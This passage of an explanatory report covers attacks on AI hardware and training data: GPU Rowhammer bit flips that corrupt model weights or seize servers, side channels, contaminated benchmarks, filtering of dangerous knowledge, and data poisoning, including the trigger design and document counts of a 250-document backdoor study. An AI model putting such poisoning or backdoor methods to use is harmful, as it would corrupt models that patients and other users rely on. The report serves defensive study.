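The usual way to flip bits in someone else's memory is Rowhammer, which researchers discovered in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. To read a cell, the chip opens its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The chip refreshes all charges many times a second, so in normal use the disturbance never builds up enough to change a bit. But a program that opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, even if that row belongs to another user and the program has no permission to write there.

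Manufacturers responded with memory that detects rows being opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers hide the rows used in the attack among decoys.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, extended the attack to separate graphics cards. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They hammered four of its memory banks (blocks of many thousands of rows) for 30 hours each and got eight bit flips in total. The most sensitive cell flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row. The same methods produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on an RTX 3080.

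Flipping a single bit in memory can reduce an AI model's accuracy to almost zero. An attacker can't move a weak memory cell, one whose bit can be flipped, but can influence what data is stored there by freeing a piece of memory just as the victim's program requests some. Researchers tested this on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights, making up to 50 attempts per model so that a different weight landed on the weak cell each time. Two of the four cells they used lined up with the highest exponent bit. The worst flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 percent to 0.02 percent, and eight attempts were usually enough to do damage on this scale. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits, and flips there left ResNet50's accuracy at 80.24 percent or higher.

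A triage model in that state would produce nonsense, and the nurses would probably notice within the hour. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, would be harder to spot. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors by flipping bits in ordinary computer memory, but they did not attempt this on the GPU.

The attack required the victim to share the card with the attacker and to have switched error correction off. In July 2025, NVIDIA responded by urging customers to switch it on (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, error correction takes up about 6.5 percent of the memory, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 percent in machine-learning programs. These losses are modest for a hospital, but some cloud companies had left error correction off to avoid them.

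### From a wrong weight to control of the server

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud companies renting out such cards with error correction off by default. Its attack targeted page tables instead of model weights. Each program on a GPU uses its own set of addresses, and a page table translates them into physical locations in memory. This translation keeps one customer's program out of another's data. If a bit flip makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to a page table, the attacker can rewrite the translations and then read or change anything on the card.

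The team used this access to copy secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and weights from a language model. They also changed a single instruction in the library that multiplies matrices, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 percent to zero. This attack leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with a clean copy would not reveal it. The team then took over the whole server by feeding false data from the GPU to NVIDIA's driver, the program on the main processor that manages the card.

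Two other groups published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that spring. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), only GPUBreach worked when the server's IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, was switched on. Error correction still stopped all three attacks because they produced so few bit flips.

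That changed in August 2026 with a fifth attack, again from Toronto. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, concentrated the hammering on the rows that matter and spent less of it on decoys. They compare the yields on the same model of card:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, error correction off |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
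| GPUThor | 114,488 |

On another card, the A5000, GPUThor reached 377,552.

### How more flips defeat error correction

The A6000 appears to protect its memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Its check bits can repair only one flip per block, so an attacker needs at least two in the same block. Suppose that f flips fall at random among n blocks. They form about f²/2 pairs, and each pair shares a block with probability 1/n, so the expected number of double flips is

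f² / (2n)

Ten times as many flips therefore give a hundred times as many doubles. GPUHammer's eight flips fell among about 34 million blocks, and the chance that any two shared a block was about one in a million. GPUThor produced about 57,000 flips in four banks of the same type of card, for which the formula predicts 49 doubles, and Lin and colleagues counted 53. Across all four card models they tested, they found 387 doubles and two triples.

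The researchers made those counts with error correction off. They could turn it on only for their own A6000, because the company that rented them the other cards did not offer the option. With it on, they recorded 94 errors that the A6000 detected but could not repair, and one triple bit flip that it did not detect.

A detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. Stopping with an alarm counts as safe behaviour for accidental faults, but an attacker can exploit it to shut down the hospital's queue. GPUThor caused about one such stop per hour. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, the card is out of service for 0.3 of every 1.32 hours, or nearly 23 percent of the time. After 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 had used up its spare rows in one bank and marked itself as defective. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

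The triple flip was worse because the card treated it as a single flip, changed a fourth bit and let every program keep running. Lin and colleagues used this error to take control of the server with both error correction and the IOMMU on. Detected errors could also lead to a takeover, but only with the IOMMU off, since programs kept running for about ten milliseconds before the driver stopped them.

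The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took over all four card models with error correction on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only for the A6000, and its estimates for the other three are based on bit flips counted without error correction.

Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use a different kind of memory, HBM, and the Toronto team has not produced a bit flip in any HBM card it tested. GPUThor also failed on the newer workstation cards in its trials. These results are reassuring for large training clusters, but they don't prove immunity. Some HBM chips correct single flips internally, which would hide them from the tester, and a different hammering pattern might work. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip, if anyone managed to cause one, would also get past the A100's error correction.

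The Next Web reports that NVIDIA now advises customers to use error correction and the IOMMU together, watch error counts and restrict untrusted programs. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal hammering, although the A6000's counter largely stops counting after a few thousand errors. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, warned its members that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. A lasting fix probably requires new memory with stronger error-correcting codes or a counter for every row.

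So far these are laboratory attacks. The Toronto researchers tested them on their own cards and on rented machines they controlled, and none of their papers describes a case of criminals or spies using Rowhammer on a GPU. The team plans to publish GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, which will make the attack easier to copy.

### Leaks through shared hardware

An attacker can also learn secrets from a chip without changing anything on it. In the simplest case, the GPU does not clear its memory between users, so the next program can read whatever the last one left there. Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated this in 2024 by recovering a language model's responses (cited in Lin et al.). At the hospital, the leftover data could include a patient's complaint as the nurse typed it.

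Other leaks come from side effects of computing, which engineers call side channels. Two programs on one GPU compete for the same memory and links, so each runs a little slower while the other is busy. By timing its own work, a spying program can track when another program running a model is busy, a pattern that depends on the size and order of the model's layers. Lin and colleagues list studies that recovered model parameters and the contents of a screen through side channels on GPUs. They also used a side channel in their own experiments. A program took about three milliseconds longer when the card had corrected a memory error, so its running time revealed a correction that was supposed to be invisible.

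A chip's power consumption can leak information about the data it is processing, because the chip draws more current when more of its circuits switch, and the number that switch depends on the data. An eavesdropper needs access to the chip's power readings or a probe near the machine, so the risk is greater for a model in a camera or car than for one in a guarded data centre.

Rowhammer might also let attackers read data. Lin and colleagues noticed that how often a bit flips depends on the values stored around it, so an attacker could in principle infer the data in neighbouring memory from flips in their own. They left that attack for future work.

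The hospital could avoid most of these leaks by renting whole GPUs instead of shares of them. That costs more, and it doesn't help if the hospital runs hostile code itself, for example inside a software package an employee downloaded.

### Drivers, firmware and the supply chain

Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness, but many attacks on computers need only a programming mistake. The GPU's driver and firmware deserve particular care. The driver has the highest privileges on the server, so a mistake in it can expose everything there. The firmware is software built into the GPU that starts it and manages its resources before any customer's program runs.

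Flaws in both turn up regularly. In 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council relayed a warning about an NVIDIA driver for Windows and Linux that failed to check an index properly. The flaw, rated 7.1 out of 10 for severity, could let an attacker tamper with data or block service. A separate notice from the council covered lesser flaws in the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer for AI work, that could expose data or allow it to be altered. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) also covered the DGX Spark, along with NVIDIA's software for managing networks.

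These notices announce flaws and are not evidence of break-ins. In 2023, however, the chip designer Arm warned of signs of limited, targeted attacks through a different graphics driver, the one for its Mali chips, which are common in phones. Owners can fix driver flaws easily by installing an update.

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip. It does nothing until a particular input arrives, then corrupts the result or leaks data. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it because the attacker chose an input that rarely occurs. A software update can't remove a circuit that was added before the chip left the factory. One company may design a chip, a second make it, and others assemble, ship and install the server, and a person with access at any of these stages could alter the product.

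Researchers have designed trojans of this sort against neural networks. Rakin and colleagues preferred bit flips because a trojan requires the attacker to change the hardware itself, which they considered impractical in many settings. A government that controls a factory might find the change much easier. It is hard to judge how likely this is in practice, because the hardware's owner would not notice a well-made trojan and so could not report it.

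### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Everything so far assumes that the hospital trusts the cloud company. Confidential computing is meant to make that trust unnecessary. The server's processor sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer for one customer, and encrypts the machine's memory so that the company's administrators can't read it. NVIDIA's version assigns one or more whole GPUs to that machine and encrypts the data sent between the machine and the GPUs.

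The hospital still has to find out whether the distant server really works this way, since an ordinary server could simply claim to. Remote attestation provides the check:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
3. The hospital sends the chip a fresh random number.
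4. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with its secret key and returns the signed report.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the certificate, looks for its random number, and compares the fingerprints with the manufacturer's published values.
6. If everything matches, the hospital sends the key that unlocks its patient records and weights.

The signature shows that the report came from a holder of a genuine chip's key, and the random number shows that it isn't a replay of an old one. The fingerprints identify the firmware but don't show whether it has flaws. A chip can pass every step even if a worn circuit in it multiplies wrongly. Attestation also can't detect false training records, a badly trained model, or a trojan that was part of the chip when it received its key. It doesn't prevent the cloud company from switching the server off.

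Giving a customer the whole GPU blocks one attack, GPUHammer, which needs the victim's data to be in the same memory bank as the attacker's. Lin and colleagues concluded that confidential computing prevents such sharing, but they had not tested Rowhammer in that setting.

The keys that sign attestation reports are a more serious weakness. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including attestation keys from Intel processors. With a stolen attestation key they could sign false reports, which also undermined confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs. The attack is a laboratory demonstration and requires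 physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attacks of this kind. But the cloud company's own staff have the easiest physical access, and customers such as hospitals use confidential computing so that they don't have to trust those staff.

The check can also fail without an attack. NVIDIA warns that some driver versions can reject a Hopper-generation GPU after it has repaired part of its own memory. A customer who follows the rules will then withhold the key from an uncompromised machine until the security team confirms that a repair caused the failure.

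## Errors and harmful content in training data

Training data is safe if it is fit for the task and contains nothing that the model should not learn or the developer should not hold, such as images of child sexual abuse, private records or instructions for making weapons. Data is fit for the task if it is accurate, current and representative of the cases the model will face.

Training data can be fit for its task but contain harmful content, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital trains a triage model on last year's records, which are complete and correctly labelled but include patients' names and addresses. The data suits the task, but the model may later reveal a patient's address to a stranger. If the hospital instead buys records from a children's clinic with every name removed, nobody's privacy suffers, but the model gets no examples of a heart attack in a seventy-year-old. Removing harmful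 content can also make data less fit for its task, because useful examples may be deleted with it.

### Wrong labels

Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels, whether or not the labels are right. Random mistakes partly cancel out. In the toy model of the triage desk, a patient with x = 2 should score 3. If half the clerks type 2 and the other half type 4, the average label is still 3 and the weight settles at the correct value of 1.5. Mistakes in the same direction don't cancel out, so if one clerk in ten types 30 instead of 3, the average label is 5.7 and the weight settles at 2.85.

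Labels can also be wrong in the test set, the examples that developers hold back to measure a finished model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They had a model predict the label of every example and flagged the examples where the prediction clashed most with the given label. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example. In the two largest sets, which had many flags, workers reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

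On average, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the errors flagged by the model. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent and ranged from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to 10.12 percent for doodles. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

If 3.3 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that is always right scores 96.7 percent, and a model that scores 98 percent must be repeating some of the labelling errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that large models repeat these errors more than small ones. Correcting the labels in ImageNet, a large photo collection, did not change the ranking of models. But if the share of mislabelled examples rose by 6 percent, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

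The right label is not always clear. The workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels but agreed on the model's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of them. They thought both labels fitted the picture in 597 cases and neither did in 293. They reached no majority on the remaining 598. Five doctors grading the urgency of the same stomach ache might be similarly divided.

### Missing groups, old records and misleading cues

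A model learns little about cases that are rare in its training data, and its average score can hide this. Suppose the triage model is wrong for 4 percent of most patients but for 40 percent of a group that makes up 2 percent of arrivals. The overall error rate is then 4.72 percent, close to the rate for most patients. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) warns of the same problem with cameras, for example when the training images were taken in daylight or by a sensor mounted in a different place.

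Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They had no labelled examples, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless documents and tested candidate filters on those. The best candidate scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms. The team then applied it to real training documents as a second check, after a filter that needed less computing power. Models trained on the filtered text showed slightly more knowledge of these weapons than models trained on unfiltered text. The team suspects that the invented documents differed too much from real ones.

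Correct data can also go out of date. Suppose doctors revised the advice on a drug two years ago, and the web holds twenty years of pages about it, with the same number from each year. Nine in ten of those pages will give the old advice, and a model trained on them will tend to repeat it because it appears more often. Adding newer pages helps only slowly, since the old ones stay online. A hospital that trains a model on its own records can more simply drop those from before the change, although this leaves it with fewer examples.

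A misleading cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why that answer is right. For example, if the clerk on a hospital's trauma desk always types in capitals, a triage model trained on the hospital's records can learn to treat capital letters as a sign of danger. It will then score well on old records but fail when a new clerk types normally.

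Test sets have the same weakness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined a public four-option multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

### Leaked test questions

A test can measure a model's skill only if the answers were not in its training data. Developers collect training text from the public web, which includes many tests, so their questions and solutions end up in the training data. The model can then score well by recalling the answers. This can create false confidence; for example, a hospital could buy a model because of a high score that is weak evidence of how well it will work on new patients.

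The clearest recent case of test problems leaking into training data is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used from 2024 to measure progress. Each problem comes from a real bug in public software, and the model has to write a fix that passes hidden checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company grew suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a setting that the problem text never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, with GPT-5 changing its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original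 human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems.

Many of the checks were faulty as well. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. The most common flaw was a check that rejected working fixes unless they were written in one particular way. If a model without leaked answers failed all 82 and solved everything else, it would score 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the last few points of progress could have come largely from memorized answers.

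OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. That July, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the successor's tasks were broken too. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Keeping test questions private is the surest protection against leaks, but it prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. People who publish tests can protect the files with a password or add a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that lets developers find and delete any page containing the test. The string works only if every copy includes it, and someone who discusses a question on a forum will probably leave it out. A milder form of leakage can occur even when no question appears in both the training and test data. The European Defence Agency points out that test data collected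 in the same way as the training data can make a model look better than it is. For example, the triage model would pass a test on records that the same clerk typed in capitals.

### Training on text that models wrote

As more of the web comes from language models, new models learn partly from the output of old ones. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, one of which describes a rare tear in the main artery. A model trained on them writes 1,000 new records, the hospital trains the next model on those alone, and the process repeats. Even if the first model reproduces the frequencies perfectly, its batch has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no case of the tear. Once a batch contains none, later models have no example to learn from, and the condition no longer appears in the records they write.

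*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, in which models get worse when trained on text generated by earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, used its output as the training set for the next model, and repeated the process over several generations. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. The damage was much milder when each generation's training set kept a tenth of the original text.

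Other researchers replied that developers rarely throw their old data away. How much difference this makes can be worked out for a single number, such as the average pulse of patients. Let σ be the spread of pulses and n the size of a batch. The average of one batch then has an error with variance σ²/n. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds an independent error of the same size, and after k generations the variance is

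k × σ²/n

If the hospital instead adds each batch to the pool, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the data, so its error counts with weight 1/k. The variance is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × σ²/n

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With σ = 20 beats a minute and n = 100, the typical error reaches 10 beats after 25 generations if batches replace each other, but stays below 2.6 beats for any number of generations if they accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a bound of this form for a simple kind of model and saw the same pattern in experiments with small language and image models.

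The reply is convincing against the claim that model-written text must ruin later models. It does assume that the human-made data stays in the pool, and that the errors are random. If every model underrates heart attacks in women, adding more of its records to the pool strengthens the mistake. (A model can also pass on traits through text that looks clean to a reader, which no count of rare cases would reveal.)

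### Abuse images and private records

Safe training data must also exclude harmful material, even if it is accurate. The best-documented failure is LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images. The nonprofit LAION had filtered it before release, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared fingerprints of the images with lists of known child sexual abuse material and found many hundreds of matches. He also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find new candidates, which outside organizations then verified.

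LAION (2024) withdrew the list and published a cleaned version eight months later. It used 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, along with Thiel's own, to find and remove 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Thiel's study had reported as live. It also removed links to pictures that might reveal private details about children, after Human Rights Watch had reported 399 of them. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the abuse material in the original list, but this holds only for material its partners knew of in July 2024, because an image that nobody has reported has no fingerprint to match. LAION also relied on exact fingerprints, which change completely when somebody resizes a picture.

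Cleaning the list does not change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the new version but called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models". One old version of Stable Diffusion remained easy to download until the week LAION released its cleaned list. It is uncertain how much a few thousand images among billions affect a model. According to the Stanford study, as quoted by 404 Media, a model may produce abuse imagery mainly by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, but the abuse images probably still have some influence. Repeated copies are a particular problem, according to the study, because they reinforce pictures of specific victims.

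Scanning data before training can keep child sexual abuse material out of it, but produces false alarms. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that in 2025 it had flagged 1,098,047 items of possible abuse material in public web data, removed them before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the items, and the other 99.6 percent were false positives.

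Errors on this scale are easy to make when the target is rare. If one item in a million is illegal, a scanner that catches every illegal item but wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand will raise about a thousand false alarms for each real find. Losing a million harmless items barely affects a training set of billions. The burden fell on NCMEC, which complained in *The Work Never Stops* (2026) that Amazon's reports contained nothing it could act on. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in AI training data that year.

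### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Text about viruses or toxins is legal and often useful, which makes it harder to decide what to remove. Developers usually let a model learn from such text and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. But the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can undo the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Removing the text before the original training is meant to keep the model from learning the knowledge at all.

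O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter first passed any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". In the main training stage, 91.58 percent of documents passed. A strict version of the filter deleted the rest. In a milder version, used for the final stage of training, a small classifier checked the remaining documents and kept the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

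The filtered models scored no better than guessing on the quiz about weapons-related biology when they had to judge each answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject matter, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a very large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and they expect that finding good training material would cost an attacker more than the computing.

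The filter also gave no protection when the dangerous facts were in the prompt. When given a paper, the filtered models could answer questions about it as well as the unfiltered one. Another technique blocked this by scrambling a finished model's internal response to dangerous topics. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text used together.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their chosen filter lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, or about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. They describe this as a reduction of a third because guessing would score 25 percent, and the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

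Filtering whole documents is crude because a filter must keep or discard an entire hospital history even if only one paragraph discusses drug doses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one variant, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

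When placeholders replaced medical tokens in the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 30. Token filtering also did less harm to the model's performance on biology, a related subject that the filtering was meant to preserve. Both methods worked better as models grew.

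The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model knows, but not how quickly somebody could teach it. *DETER* (2026) measured that speed, again with medicine. A filtered model with about a billion weights caught up with an unfiltered one on medical articles after fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The method that *DETER* proposes, which trains the model to predict medical text badly, raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is about 21 times as much text but still very little.

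These figures seem to conflict with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. This may be partly because *DETER* measures how well a model predicts the next word of an article, which depends heavily on vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge. It would be rash to assume that a filtered model will stay ignorant if a determined person has a good collection of relevant texts to give it.

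Filtering seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that a model needs to have seen some abuse to recognise and refuse it, whereas it learns a laboratory protocol from a few documents and cannot do so if they are removed. Rathi and Radford's result fits this idea, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one.

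### What filtering costs

Filtering takes little compute, as the *Deep Ignorance* filter showed, but the loss of useful knowledge is a larger drawback. That filter's strict version discarded 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage, many of them presumably harmless biology, and Chen and colleagues found that setting their threshold too strictly hurt chemistry and biology most. The triage model needs to know about poisons and infections, so a hospital might reasonably refuse a model whose developer had filtered out material on those subjects.

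Developers also filter text for quality, but the benefit may shrink as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered collections of web text with the raw pool they came from. Filtered text was better for a model with 15 million weights at every compute budget tested, but the raw pool gave the lowest loss for a model with a billion weights and enough compute. This suggests that large models can tolerate a lot of low-quality text. However, the study measured how well models predict text on average, and a model can do that well while repeating false claims in the text.

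*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a different objection, about who decides what to filter. A government could use the same filters to remove information about a massacre or an opposition party from a model's training data. Users would find this harder to notice than a refusal, because the model would lack the information rather than decline to give it. The risk is real, but a government could build a crude keyword filter for this purpose without help from safety research. Publishing what a filter removes would make abuse easier to detect, but a full list of removed weapons documents would also help people find them.

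### Why nobody can certify a large corpus

Three practices make training data safer. Documentation records the data's source, its collection date and what was removed. Deduplication deletes repeated copies, so a model is less likely to memorise a person's record or a leaked test question. Auditors examine samples of the data or search it for known problems.

Documentation, deduplication and searches for known material all have limits. Documentation describes what the developer did, but it does not fix a bad filter. It is also often missing. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content, but none gives precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Deduplication catches exact and near copies but can miss a translation or a paraphrase. Like LAION's fingerprints, a search for known material cannot find material that has not already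 been identified.

Auditors can find problems that nobody has listed by reading a random sample of documents. If they read n documents and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate of bad documents is below about 3/n. This works well for common faults. For example, if auditors checked 3,000 of the hospital's records and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand of its labels is wrong.

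Auditing a random sample by hand is impractical for finding rare faults. The 1,008 live links made up one in 5.8 million of LAION-5B's entries. Auditors would have to look at about 17 million images to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. At five seconds each, that would take 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person. A language model's training data can contain trillions of words, and faults in text are harder to spot than faults in images, because the auditor has to know that a dose is wrong or that a sentence comes from a private letter. Deliberate poisoning is even harder to find, because the attacker can choose wording that looks ordinary to an auditor.

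## Poisoning and theft of training data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. For example, an attacker could poison a hospital's triage model without breaking into the hospital's computers if the model learned general language from web pages that anyone can write. Theft is simpler because the thief only has to copy the data, leaving the original unchanged.

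ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* distinguishes nontargeted attacks, which lower a model's overall performance, from targeted ones, which produce an output the attacker has chosen. The usual targeted attack is a backdoor. In an example from ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks*, a model answers questions about a public figure normally but insults her when a question contains a nonsense word.

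### What poisoned data rewards

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, so a false record pushes the model towards a false answer. In the toy model of the triage desk, such records shift the weight just as clerks' one-sided mistakes do. If an attacker adds one record with a score of 0 for every 99 true ones, the weight settles at 1.485 instead of 1.5, a change too small for patients to notice. To halve the score, the attacker would need to supply half of the records. Because true and false labels affect the same weight, the damage depends on the share of the data that is false.

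A backdoor avoids this competition. Give the toy model a second weight, v, that counts only when the complaint contains an odd word such as "marzipan":

score = w × x + v × t

Here t is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The true records all have t = 0. The attacker's records have x = 2, t = 1 and a score of 0. With w = 1.5 and v = −3 the model fits both the true and the false records perfectly, so losing either behaviour would not reduce the training error. Patients who don't mention marzipan get the right score, so the model passes every ordinary test.

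The gradient for v is 2 × (score − label) × t, which is zero for every true record, so only poisoned records change v. If w is already 1.5 and η is 0.05, each poisoned record moves v a tenth of the remaining distance to −3, and 22 of them move it 90 percent of the starting distance. It takes 22 whether the hospital has a thousand true records or a million. A real network has no separate weight for marzipan, so clean examples can disturb what it has learned about the trigger. But the toy model shows why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the training data.

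Poisoning can work without a trigger when the training data contains little about a subject. If the web has only a few accurate pages about a drug, a few false ones make up a large share of the text about it. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, in a 2025 test by Alber and colleagues, false medical text amounting to 0.001 percent of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8 percent. Scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

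### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments usually fixed the share of poisoned text, for example at 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, which is a lot for an attacker to place on the web. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute fixed the number of poisoned documents instead (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount.

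Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

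The team had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure that is high for gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. "Near-constant" in the title is fair, though results differed somewhat between sizes. In a chart published by Anthropic, 250 documents raise perplexity by about 240 points in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the three others. With 500 documents, the curves for the four models largely overlap.

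For the 13-billion model, Souly and colleagues give the poisoned share as 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The arithmetic is

0.0000016 × 260,000,000,000 = 416,000 tokens

or 1,664 tokens per document. They report an average of 1,680 and a total of 420,000, and rounding in the percentage explains the gap. In the smallest model's 12 billion tokens, the same documents make up 0.0035 percent. The share therefore varied by a factor of about 22, and the attack worked at both ends.

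Cheaper experiments gave the same picture. The team resumed the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one batch was less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. (The toy model would behave the same way if it averaged its poisoned records into one step.)

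The rule also held in fine-tuning. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 percent, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted this formula to the results, with n for the size of the set and β for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so the figure is a rough guide. The learning rate mattered more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20.

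### Harmful actions and later training

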